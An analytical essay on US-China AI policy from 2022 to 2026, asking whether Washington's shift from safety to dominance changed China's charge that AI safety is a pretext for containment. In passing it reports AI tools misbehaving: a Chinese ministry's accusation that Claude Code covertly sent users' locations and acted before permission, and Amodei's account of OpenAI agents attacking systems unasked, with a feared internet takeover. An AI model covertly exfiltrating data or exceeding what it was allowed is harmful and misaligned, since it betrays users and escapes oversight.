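# How the US turn from AI safety to security and dominance affected the claim that safety is a pretext for containing China

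## What the pretext claim says and where it stood before 2025

Chinese officials, state media and some Chinese scholars have argued for several years that Western governments present limits on artificial intelligence as safety or security measures but intend them to hold China back. This pretext claim took shape while the Biden administration was both restricting chip sales to China and building institutions for AI safety, including the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it announced in 2023 within the standards agency NIST. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety", declared a race for dominance and renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Did this turn weaken the Chinese claim, confirm it or change its target?

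The US turn from AI safety to security and dominance mostly changed the target of the claim that safety is a pretext for containing China. After Washington stopped talking about safety, Chinese speakers kept making the accusation, but aimed it at measures that Washington defends on security grounds and, in 2026, at American AI companies that called for a slowdown. They could also point to open American talk of dominance, which supports the view that Washington wants to stay ahead but not the view that it hides this. By September 2026, the Chinese experts whom Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, interviewed for the state-run Global Times saw both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as serving containment, a policy of limiting another state's power, here by slowing its AI development.

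### Motive, effect and target

The pretext claim combines a claim about motive, that Washington does not act on the reason it gives, with a claim about effect, that the measure slows Chinese AI, whatever anyone intended. A person can accept either without the other. A rule adopted in good faith to keep chips out of weapons laboratories will also leave Chinese hospitals and start-ups with fewer chips. Officials may also write a rule to cripple a rival and fail, or even help it. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that outside controls were speeding up China's efforts to build its own technology.

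Evidence of harm therefore cannot establish motive. A hostile motive also doesn't always involve a pretext, because a pretext requires some concealment. An official who says openly that the United States should stay as far ahead of China as it can is describing something close to containment without hiding it.

The accusation has also had three separate targets: compute controls (export restrictions on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them), safety norms and the institutes that promote them, and proposals to pause developing frontier models (the most capable of their time). Before 2025 it was strong against compute controls and surprisingly weak against pauses.

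### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. In the press release announcing the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said that China used such technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. One official tied China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 to surveillance and military modernization. None of them mentioned the danger that an AI system might escape human control. If these controls had a pretext, it was military security rather than AI safety, so a later government could drop the word "safety" without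 changing the rationale for the controls.

The pretext argument draws on a 16 September speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). The Bureau itself tied the new controls to that aim at a public briefing on 13 October, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported. The state newspaper China Daily (2022) soon argued that the two rationales conflicted, because Washington claimed to be preventing military use while Sullivan's remarks showed it was acting before China had put the technology to any use at all.

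This is a fair point, but it is weaker evidence of a pretext than it seems. A government that fears a rival's army may sincerely want the largest technological lead it can get, and Sullivan called leadership in these fields a national security imperative. He also said so in public, which makes a hidden motive less likely. The design of the rule is probably better evidence for the Chinese side. For goods going to advanced chip plants in China, the Bureau set a "presumption of denial" if the plant had Chinese owners and promised case-by-case decisions if it had multinational ones. This distinction was based on ownership, regardless of whether the plant served the military. Defenders can reply that chips are hard to trace once they leave the factory, and officials complained in the same release that host governments sometimes block American checks on where goods end up.

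The rule's intended effect was less open to dispute, and it was broader than keeping high-end chips out of weapons. All such chips had some connection to the United States, and China lacked equivalent substitutes. According to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls*, the rule therefore sought to prevent China from using, manufacturing and developing high-end chips.

### Safety summits, the Geneva talks and the institute network

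Beijing's official texts were milder on safety norms. President Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023, a day after Washington announced tighter chip rules, according to International Business Times. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", wording that closely fits the chip controls. But it also called for risk-based testing and for AI that "always remains under human control", so Beijing accepted much of the safety agenda while objecting to exclusion.

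At a briefing for foreign media, a Chinese official denounced a "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and called common development a prerequisite for common governance, according to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. On this view, a country that withholds chips weakens its own standing to ask for shared rules, even if the risks those rules address are real.

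Two weeks after the Initiative, China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. It joined 27 other countries and the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. The Chinese delegation also promoted the new Initiative there, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China's attendance is weak evidence that it believed the warning. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, pointed out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had often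 worried about being excluded from international rule-making.

American and Chinese officials then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) described the subject as "AI risk and safety" and added that the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported that the Chinese side discussed AI risks and also protested against American "restrictions and repression". It presented these as separate points and did not report the Chinese delegation calling the American concern with safety a cover for the restrictions.

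A week later, in Seoul, a group of governments including the United States and Britain agreed to cooperate through their AI safety institutes. The network that emerged was narrower than the "internationally inclusive" research network the Bletchley signatories had resolved to support. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. China was not a member, and the United States became the first chair.

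A Chinese official could easily see this as one of the "exclusive groups" of the year before. A more innocent explanation is that the network had no obvious Chinese counterpart to admit, because China had not announced plans for a formal safety institute, as Wasil and Durgin (2024) observed in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. That explanation is incomplete, because the founders also accepted "government mandated offices" that were not institutes. On the other hand, the US Department of Commerce said that scientists from governments outside the network would join the San Francisco meeting. The membership list is consistent with either a deliberate policy of exclusion or a club of allies that already had the right offices.

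In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, described China's AI Safety and Development Network as equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) also accused the United States of consistently trying to block China's technological progress, and counted such interference as a safety concern in itself. This reverses the pretext claim, because Fu objected that containment gets in the way of safety, which presupposes that safety is worth having.

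### Pauses, and Chinese fears about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the proposal, as the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* recorded, and the state newspaper China Daily ran an opinion piece on the letter titled *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). The letter came less than six months after the US chip controls, so it would have been easy to call the proposal a pretext for containing China.

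A survey from the same days, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), points the same way. Of the 566 people in China who answered its online questionnaire, about 33% supported some form of pause, 31% opposed it and 30% thought it would not work. Opponents and doubters said that large models do more good than harm, that governance and development should go together, or that nobody would really stop. Some called the letter "just a show". The reasons the researchers listed do not include a suspicion that the letter was meant to hold China back. The respondents were not a representative sample of the country, since they answered an anonymous online form and 92% already knew about giant models, but people like them would probably have voiced the suspicion if it had been common.

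One likely reason for the restraint is that leading Chinese scientists had the same fears. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes originated with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, years before those institutes existed. In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a major Chinese AI laboratory and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, coauthored a paper on machines that improve themselves. He and his coauthors argued that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an influential government adviser, joined Western researchers in a paper that named human extinction as a possible outcome of unchecked AI.

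Chinese officials later voiced similar concerns, in vaguer terms. Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan noted that they put the call in a passage on threats to the public, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with the control of online content elsewhere. It is harder to say how common the concern was. Wasil and Durgin collected many such statements from both countries, but they searched specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows only that some senior people were worried.

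China's own premier and leading scientists describe the danger, which rules out the crudest version of the pretext claim, that the West made it up. The Chinese government can still say that Americans invoke the danger selectively, and it can still want to catch up. Sheehan cites an old party saying that Chinese policy advisers often repeat: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

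### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word for "security" in that saying, *anquan* (安全), also means "safety". Sheehan warns that this overlap blurs the line between extreme risks from AI and a much wider range of concerns, from cybersecurity to politically sensitive content. The Chinese readout of the Geneva talks, which Geopolitechs printed in the original, uses *anquan* for "safe" in China's promise to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and for "security" in the job title of a White House official for technology and national security.

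Chinese standards documents use *anquan* in this broad sense. In a 2024 document on generative AI, a Chinese standards committee told companies to be wary of models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin show that the committee also put content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main *anquan* risks. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, found the same mixture in standards from March 2025, which put violations of "core socialist values" first in a list of 31 risks. A Chinese official who endorses "AI safety" may therefore mean protection against any of these risks.

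The shared word also makes the American turn hard to see in Chinese. When a speaker in Washington replaces "AI safety" with "AI security", the subject changes in English, but a Chinese translator may use the same two characters for both. Beijing's standard complaint about "overstretching national security", meaning the use of security as a reason to restrict trade and technology, also contains the word and could apply to either term. The American institute's new name does show the change, because "standards" and "innovation" have their own Chinese translations, distinct from the word for "safety". Chinese authors can also mark the change when they write in English. In April 2026, Xiao described a move from AI safety to a "more security-driven paradigm" and warned that security narratives could become "tools of exclusion".

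### Three readings of 2025

The turn in Washington may have affected each target differently, so the three readings that follow can each be partly right.

**The turn weakens the claim.** If American officials had used AI safety as cover for containing China, a government even more intent on winning had every reason to keep that cover. If this reading is right, the new officials should treat safety rules as a burden on American companies, and Chinese attacks on American safety institutions should fade because they have lost their target. However, Trump's officials did not build those institutions, so their indifference to safety is little evidence of whether the people who did were sincere. They may also have found that "security" works just as well as a pretext.

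**The turn confirms the claim.** On this reading, Washington now states its real aim openly. If so, we would expect Chinese speakers to quote American texts as admissions, the compute controls to survive or tighten without being justified by safety, and the renamed institute to turn its attention to Chinese models. Large sales of advanced chips to China would count against this reading, at least if containment means denying China the technology. They might fit a policy of making China dependent on it. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip exports as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark that recalled the Opium Wars in China, according to The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*. Another difficulty for this reading is that Sullivan had already announced in 2022 that the US would pursue the largest possible lead.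 Open talk of dominance adds to the evidence for containment, but officials who state their aims openly have less to hide behind a pretext.

**The turn moves the claim to a new target.** On this view, critics should stop accusing government safety bodies and instead accuse whoever next combines warnings of danger with limits on China, whether through security measures or at private companies. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported one such combination: in a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions on China. An accusation that shifts targets this easily is hard to test. Qi's experts saw containment as the motive both for wanting to slow down and for refusing to, but neither policy is evidence of that motive if the opposite policy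 also counts as proof.

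## What the US government said: speeches, orders and plans

If the US government confirmed the claim in 2025 that safety is a pretext for containing China, the evidence should be in its own documents. American officials issued four important ones between January and July 2025, and two more in June 2026. They declared dominance as the goal in the first and named China only in the fourth. They also kept much of the testing that used to be called safety work.

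### The January order

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, whose title began "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". On 23 January he replaced it with *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The word "safe" appears in the new order only in the title of the revoked one.

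Trump's January order cancelled less than its tone implies. He had officials review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of dominance. He did not mention AISI, which left its future open. He also did not mention China or any other rival. Although a country can pursue dominance by slowing others down, every instruction in the order concerns the American government's own rules and plans, so the order is weak evidence of containment.

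### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories.

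Vance kept the restrictions on adversaries. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". The phrase "that threaten all of our people" could limit the promise to weapons and similar capabilities, but he did not say which he meant.

Vance also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidized technology, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. He did not name China in this passage, but most listeners would have understood that he meant it. The warning was an attempt to limit China's technology sales, in addition to the chip controls that limit what it can buy.

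Within 15 minutes he both mocked safety and promised restrictions, so he evidently did not think he needed safety to justify them.

### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

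The department gave the new centre, CAISI, six tasks, three of which would also have suited the old one. CAISI was to help write voluntary guidelines for securing AI systems, test models by agreement with their developers, and coordinate evaluations with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" probably excludes more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping human control.

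The other three tasks look outward:

- CAISI was to compare American and "adversary" AI systems and to track both the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- It was to search adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence".
- It was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

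The last task is the sharpest break with 2024, when the United States chaired the network of safety institutes.

The end of the statement supports Chinese suspicions better than the new name does. CAISI was to collaborate regularly with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip controls. In principle, CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models could therefore inform decisions about which chips China may buy. But two bureaus of one department also have ordinary reasons to talk, and the department did not describe what the collaboration would involve.

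### The Action Plan

The White House published the plan that Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated it the same day in the center's *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win that race as it won the space race. The reason given is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

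The White House now named China. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This gave a test of political content to a body founded to study safety. Chinese standards committees had already mixed political content with safety by listing offences against socialist values among *anquan* risks. The White House was doing something similar, although it asked for published evaluations and did not ban the models.

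Another passage is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". In it, the White House said that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and similar organizations called for burdensome regulation, promoted cultural agendas through vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last complaint concerns China, but the heading presents a general dislike of international regulation as a contest with Beijing.

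The plan's passage on compute controls matters most for the pretext claim because it added the chips' economic value to the stated reasons for withholding them, alongside the military grounds given in 2022. The White House wrote that advanced computing power enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", so denying it to foreign adversaries is "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan also called for checks on where chips are located, new controls on components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs or other pressure on allies that sold China what American companies could not.

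A Chinese critic could hardly ask for a better quotation in support of containment, though it does little to show a pretext.

The plan also offered American chips, models and standards to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". Trump had already withdrawn Biden's last and widest export rule. Janet Egan of CNAS saw a "markedly different approach" from Biden's, which had relied heavily on controlling chip exports. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing dominance and asking allies to depend on American technology, and wrote that allies already worried that Washington would use its economic leverage against them.

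### What survived the change of name

The Action Plan kept much of the technical safety agenda of the Biden years. The White House wanted CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. It also conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness to attack.

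The White House now justified safety work differently. It wanted interpretability research because an unpredictable model is hard to use in defence, and it wanted models tested for weapons risks partly because American models offer "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. But it told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

This continuity is modest evidence against the idea that safety was only a pretext. Officials who openly scorned the word "safety", and no longer needed it to defend chip controls, still thought the tests worth running. They may have valued the tests mainly as a way to assess China. That would explain the tests of foreign models, but not a research programme on why American models behave as they do.

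### The June 2026 order and memorandum

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

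The scheme is voluntary, and Trump ruled out mandatory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the final text was almost the same as a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

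Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive to the military and the intelligence agencies. Its stated aim was "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and it replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. Trump told the agencies to adopt frontier models faster. He also required the systems they use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Safety researchers would recognize the idea, but neither the memorandum nor the earlier order contains the word "safety". Neither document names China.

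In the memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI technologies and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or "strategic competitiveness". On this view, another country's AI regulation can be a hostile act, which is roughly what Beijing had long said about Washington's.

Readers disagreed about whether the order and the memorandum made US AI policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which the government left companies fairly free. The privacy group EPIC titled its account of the memorandum *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The title of a paper from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*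 (2026), fits both texts. The order gives the government an early look at what companies build, and the memorandum lets the military and intelligence agencies use AI sooner. An administration that cares about security and distrusts regulation could want both.

### Pauses and guardrails

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown. The administration "flatly rejected" the idea and cited the race with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Trump argued that slowing down would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported for the Associated Press.

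Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the AI talks with Beijing. On 8 September, a few days before the dispute, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

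If losing the lead is the biggest risk, slowing down is dangerous unless China slows down too. If both countries kept to a slowdown, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, so opponents would have to argue that China might not comply.

Trump's position is hard to reconcile with the view that pauses are an American device for holding China back. He was the president most openly committed to beating China, and he rejected a slowdown because he thought it would help China. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different proposals in mind. A slowdown by American companies alone would have a very different effect from one combined with continued chip restrictions, the combination Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed.

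The administration was less consistent on guardrails. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, they agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent treated the US lead in AI as a reason to talk to China. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May he said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. In November he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Xi had called for much the same in his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. By the time Bessent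 spoke in November, the administration preferred the term "superintelligence", and much of the safety agenda had returned under that name.

### Washington's own charges of pretext

American officials also accused others of hiding behind safety and security. In Paris, Vance said that the companies asking most aggressively for regulation were often those already ahead in the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules are "for the benefit of the incumbent". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and his allies dismissed the company heads' calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. In an interview reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), Bessent said that the laboratories had to take responsibility for their risks.

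When Lutnick renamed AISI, he said, "For far too long, censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ..." Beijing makes nearly the same complaint about overstretching national security, but names a different victim. Lutnick then promised that American AI would remain secure by "our national security standards", so he kept using the justification he had criticized his predecessors for using. The Action Plan's complaint about Chinese companies is milder, because it accuses them of steering international standards, not of inventing a danger.

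These charges have the same weakness as the Chinese one, because they infer a motive from who benefits. Vance named no rule that had served an incumbent, and Lutnick gave no example. Still, the charges made suspicion of safety arguments respectable in Washington, and a Chinese official could now cite the American vice president for the general point that safety rules may serve somebody's interests. None of these officials said that the interest was containing China.

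### Declared aims and motives

The documents are good evidence of the American government's declared aims. From January 2025 it openly sought dominance in AI, and from July it openly treated denying chips to adversaries as partly a matter of competition. The documents are weaker evidence of motive, because each was meant to persuade a particular audience. Vance was addressing governments that might buy Chinese equipment or regulate American companies. Trump's warnings about losing to China were aimed largely at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI down, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. Used this way, the Chinese threat is an argument for deregulation at home, and may itself be partly a pretext.

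The texts are even weaker evidence about the Biden administration. Lutnick claimed that its officials used national security to restrain American innovators, which is nearly the opposite of what Beijing alleged. Evidence of those officials' motives has to come from their own record.

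## What Chinese officials, state media and scholars said before and after

The American documents of 2025 contained plenty for Chinese critics to quote, but officials in Beijing hardly used them in their first replies to the new administration. They mostly repeated complaints they had already made about the previous one. The clearest attempt to base an accusation on the American retreat from safety came in August 2026 and was aimed mainly at a company, Anthropic.

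### The replies of 2025

On 12 February, the day after Vance's Paris speech, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", overstretching national security and politicizing trade and technology, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). His remark about ideological lines nearly repeats the 2023 Initiative, but is milder than the Initiative because it omits the charge that such lines serve to obstruct other countries' AI development. His complaint about overstretching security fits Vance's warnings about Chinese equipment and has little to do with what Vance said about safety.

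Guo added that China takes the safety and security of AI seriously. He did not contrast this with Vance's mockery of safety, or with the American refusal to sign the summit's declaration, which called for safe and trustworthy AI and which China had signed. If Beijing had regarded American safety talk as a pretext for containment, this was a good opportunity to say that the US had dropped it. But the omission proves little, because spokespeople prefer stock phrases.

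Fu Ying, the former vice minister, published her article nine days later. She accused "some major countries" of trying to shut down platforms for cooperation, without naming Vance. She also described a disagreement in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, who had reservations about open-source models. She replied that openness helps people find vulnerabilities sooner, and that the opacity of some large companies' models worried her more. Her argument makes closed models the safety problem, and Chinese state media made much the same case against Anthropic eighteen months later.

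In July 2025, a few days after the White House published its plan for AI dominance, Beijing issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which kept safety among its principles. A month later, the state magazine Beijing Review came close to saying outright that safety is a pretext for containing China. Lan (2025), in *AI*, warned that the world cannot attain the security it needs when "AI security governance becomes a tool for a major power to contain others".

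Lan's examples were bills in the US Congress that would put kill switches and tracking devices into AI chips. The column lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the agency that housed AISI, as ordinary regulation beside Chinese and European rules, and Lan did not attack American safety norms. The column opens with a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that AI could act as an "ideological instigator", so Lan accepted a very broad idea of security in China while objecting to one in the US.

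### Xi in Shanghai and the charge of hegemonism

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, just after 30 countries, including China, had agreed to set up WAICO, China's new AI cooperation organization. He spent one of the four parts of his speech on safety and urged countries to always keep AI under human control, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). He also asked his audience to oppose overstretching national security and "placing one's own security above that of other countries". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described this as a longstanding Chinese complaint.

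Xi had also supported human control of AI and opposed exclusion in 2023, and his position had barely changed since. But the speech put more emphasis on developing countries. Xi promised them 5,000 training places, and promised 30 of them access to a Chinese weather-warning tool.

The commerce ministry used harsher language that summer. During the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close enough to the best American ones to shock Silicon Valley. Americans then argued over whether Chinese companies had "distilled" American models, or trained their own on the American models' outputs. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, the ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism", Xiao wrote. In September, three American security agencies described Chinese distillation as "aggressive, malicious". The ministry replied that many companies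 use the technique and that Washington wanted to monopolize the AI industry, Castillo and Chan reported.

"Hegemonism" is an accusation of seeking domination, and an administration whose declared goal is dominance can hardly deny all of it. Only the phrase "double standards" suggests that Washington is insincere, and that insincerity would be about copying, which has little to do with AI safety.

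### The Yuyuan Tantian post

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted by far the most detailed of these statements, *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), on 30 August. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) translates the title as "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" and notes that the account often signals official thinking. The post is therefore better evidence of Beijing's position than a newspaper column would be, but officials can disown it more easily than a ministry's statement. It was probably also a bargaining position, since the two governments were preparing talks on AI.

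The writers began with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China's industry ministry had accused it of containing a backdoor that sent users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without consent. The writers also cited a developer who had found in January that the tool was contacting a website every few seconds, and others who complained that it reported which sites they were about to visit before they had given permission. They added that since 14 August the tool itself had decided by default which actions needed a user's approval.

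The writers added that Washington should have been the firmest guardian of safety boundaries but had "repeatedly retreated". They cited the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order, which cut the government's early access to a model to 30 days, from 90 in a first draft. They said Washington had retreated to preserve its technological hegemony.

They then accused the United States of trying to turn its own boundaries into default rules for the world. They argued that American proposals to control frontier models would have China accept an order that American companies had helped define.

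A government can abandon safety boundaries and still impose them on others if it exempts its own companies and restricts their rivals. That double standard would be better evidence of a pretext than any amount of harm to China, because a government that believed in the danger would restrict the most capable models first. The writers themselves say those models are American, with Claude models in the top three places on leading rankings.

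The evidence for the two halves is thin, though. The writers based the "retreat" on a comparison of a final order with an earlier draft, not with any rule that had been in force. They did not mention Vance's speech, the 2025 Action Plan or the renaming of AISI, which would have been stronger evidence. To show that Washington wants to bind the world, they cited an older essay by Dario Amodei on an alliance of democracies that would control the AI supply chain, along with Anthropic's lobbying and its $40 million gift to a group concerned with AI regulation. They also mentioned Americans who were discussing how to get China to agree to limits on dangerous models, which is different from imposing limits on China.

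Translation makes the two charges look more different than they are. Both use the phrase *anquan bianjie* (安全边界), which Bloomberg translates as "security boundaries" in the charge that Washington neglects them and as "safety boundaries" in the charge that Washington exports them. The verb translated as "retreated", *rangbu* (让步), can also mean making concessions, which suggests a government giving in to its companies more than one losing interest in safety.

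The post ends with two conditions for serious talks:

- Both countries must jointly draw the line between real security threats and mere technological competition. They could then test and restrict capabilities that might do severe damage, and leave ordinary research and business alone.
- Washington must show that its rules bind American companies. It should first investigate how companies such as Anthropic identify their users, publish the purpose and scope of those systems, and have outsiders audit them.

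Joint testing would be pointless if Americans had invented the danger. The writers objected to who defines it.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Two weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave them a much better target for criticism with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

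He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step partly resembles the audits that Yuyuan Tantian had demanded, but the evaluators would check safety practices rather than the collection of users' data.

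In the plan, China limits how far America can slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarizes the reasoning that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend up to a year on caution. Amodei therefore wanted stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. He believed these would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

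Denying China chips therefore serves a real purpose in a safety plan. But companies that use their lead to be cautious lose some of it, and Amodei also promised that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead or its companies' commercial advantage. He had a separate military reason for wanting that lead, which would remain if researchers solved the safety problem. Even if Chinese projects avoided the risks of losing control, he wrote, they could dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones.

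Within a day, the Global Times' editors called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was to curb China's AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). They also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so unlike some earlier critics, they did not deny the danger. When Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, Chen's *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计*, a column on the Global Times' Chinese-language site, called fears for human survival laughable and treated Anthropic's safety message as branding, since the company had filed for a stock market listing three days before.

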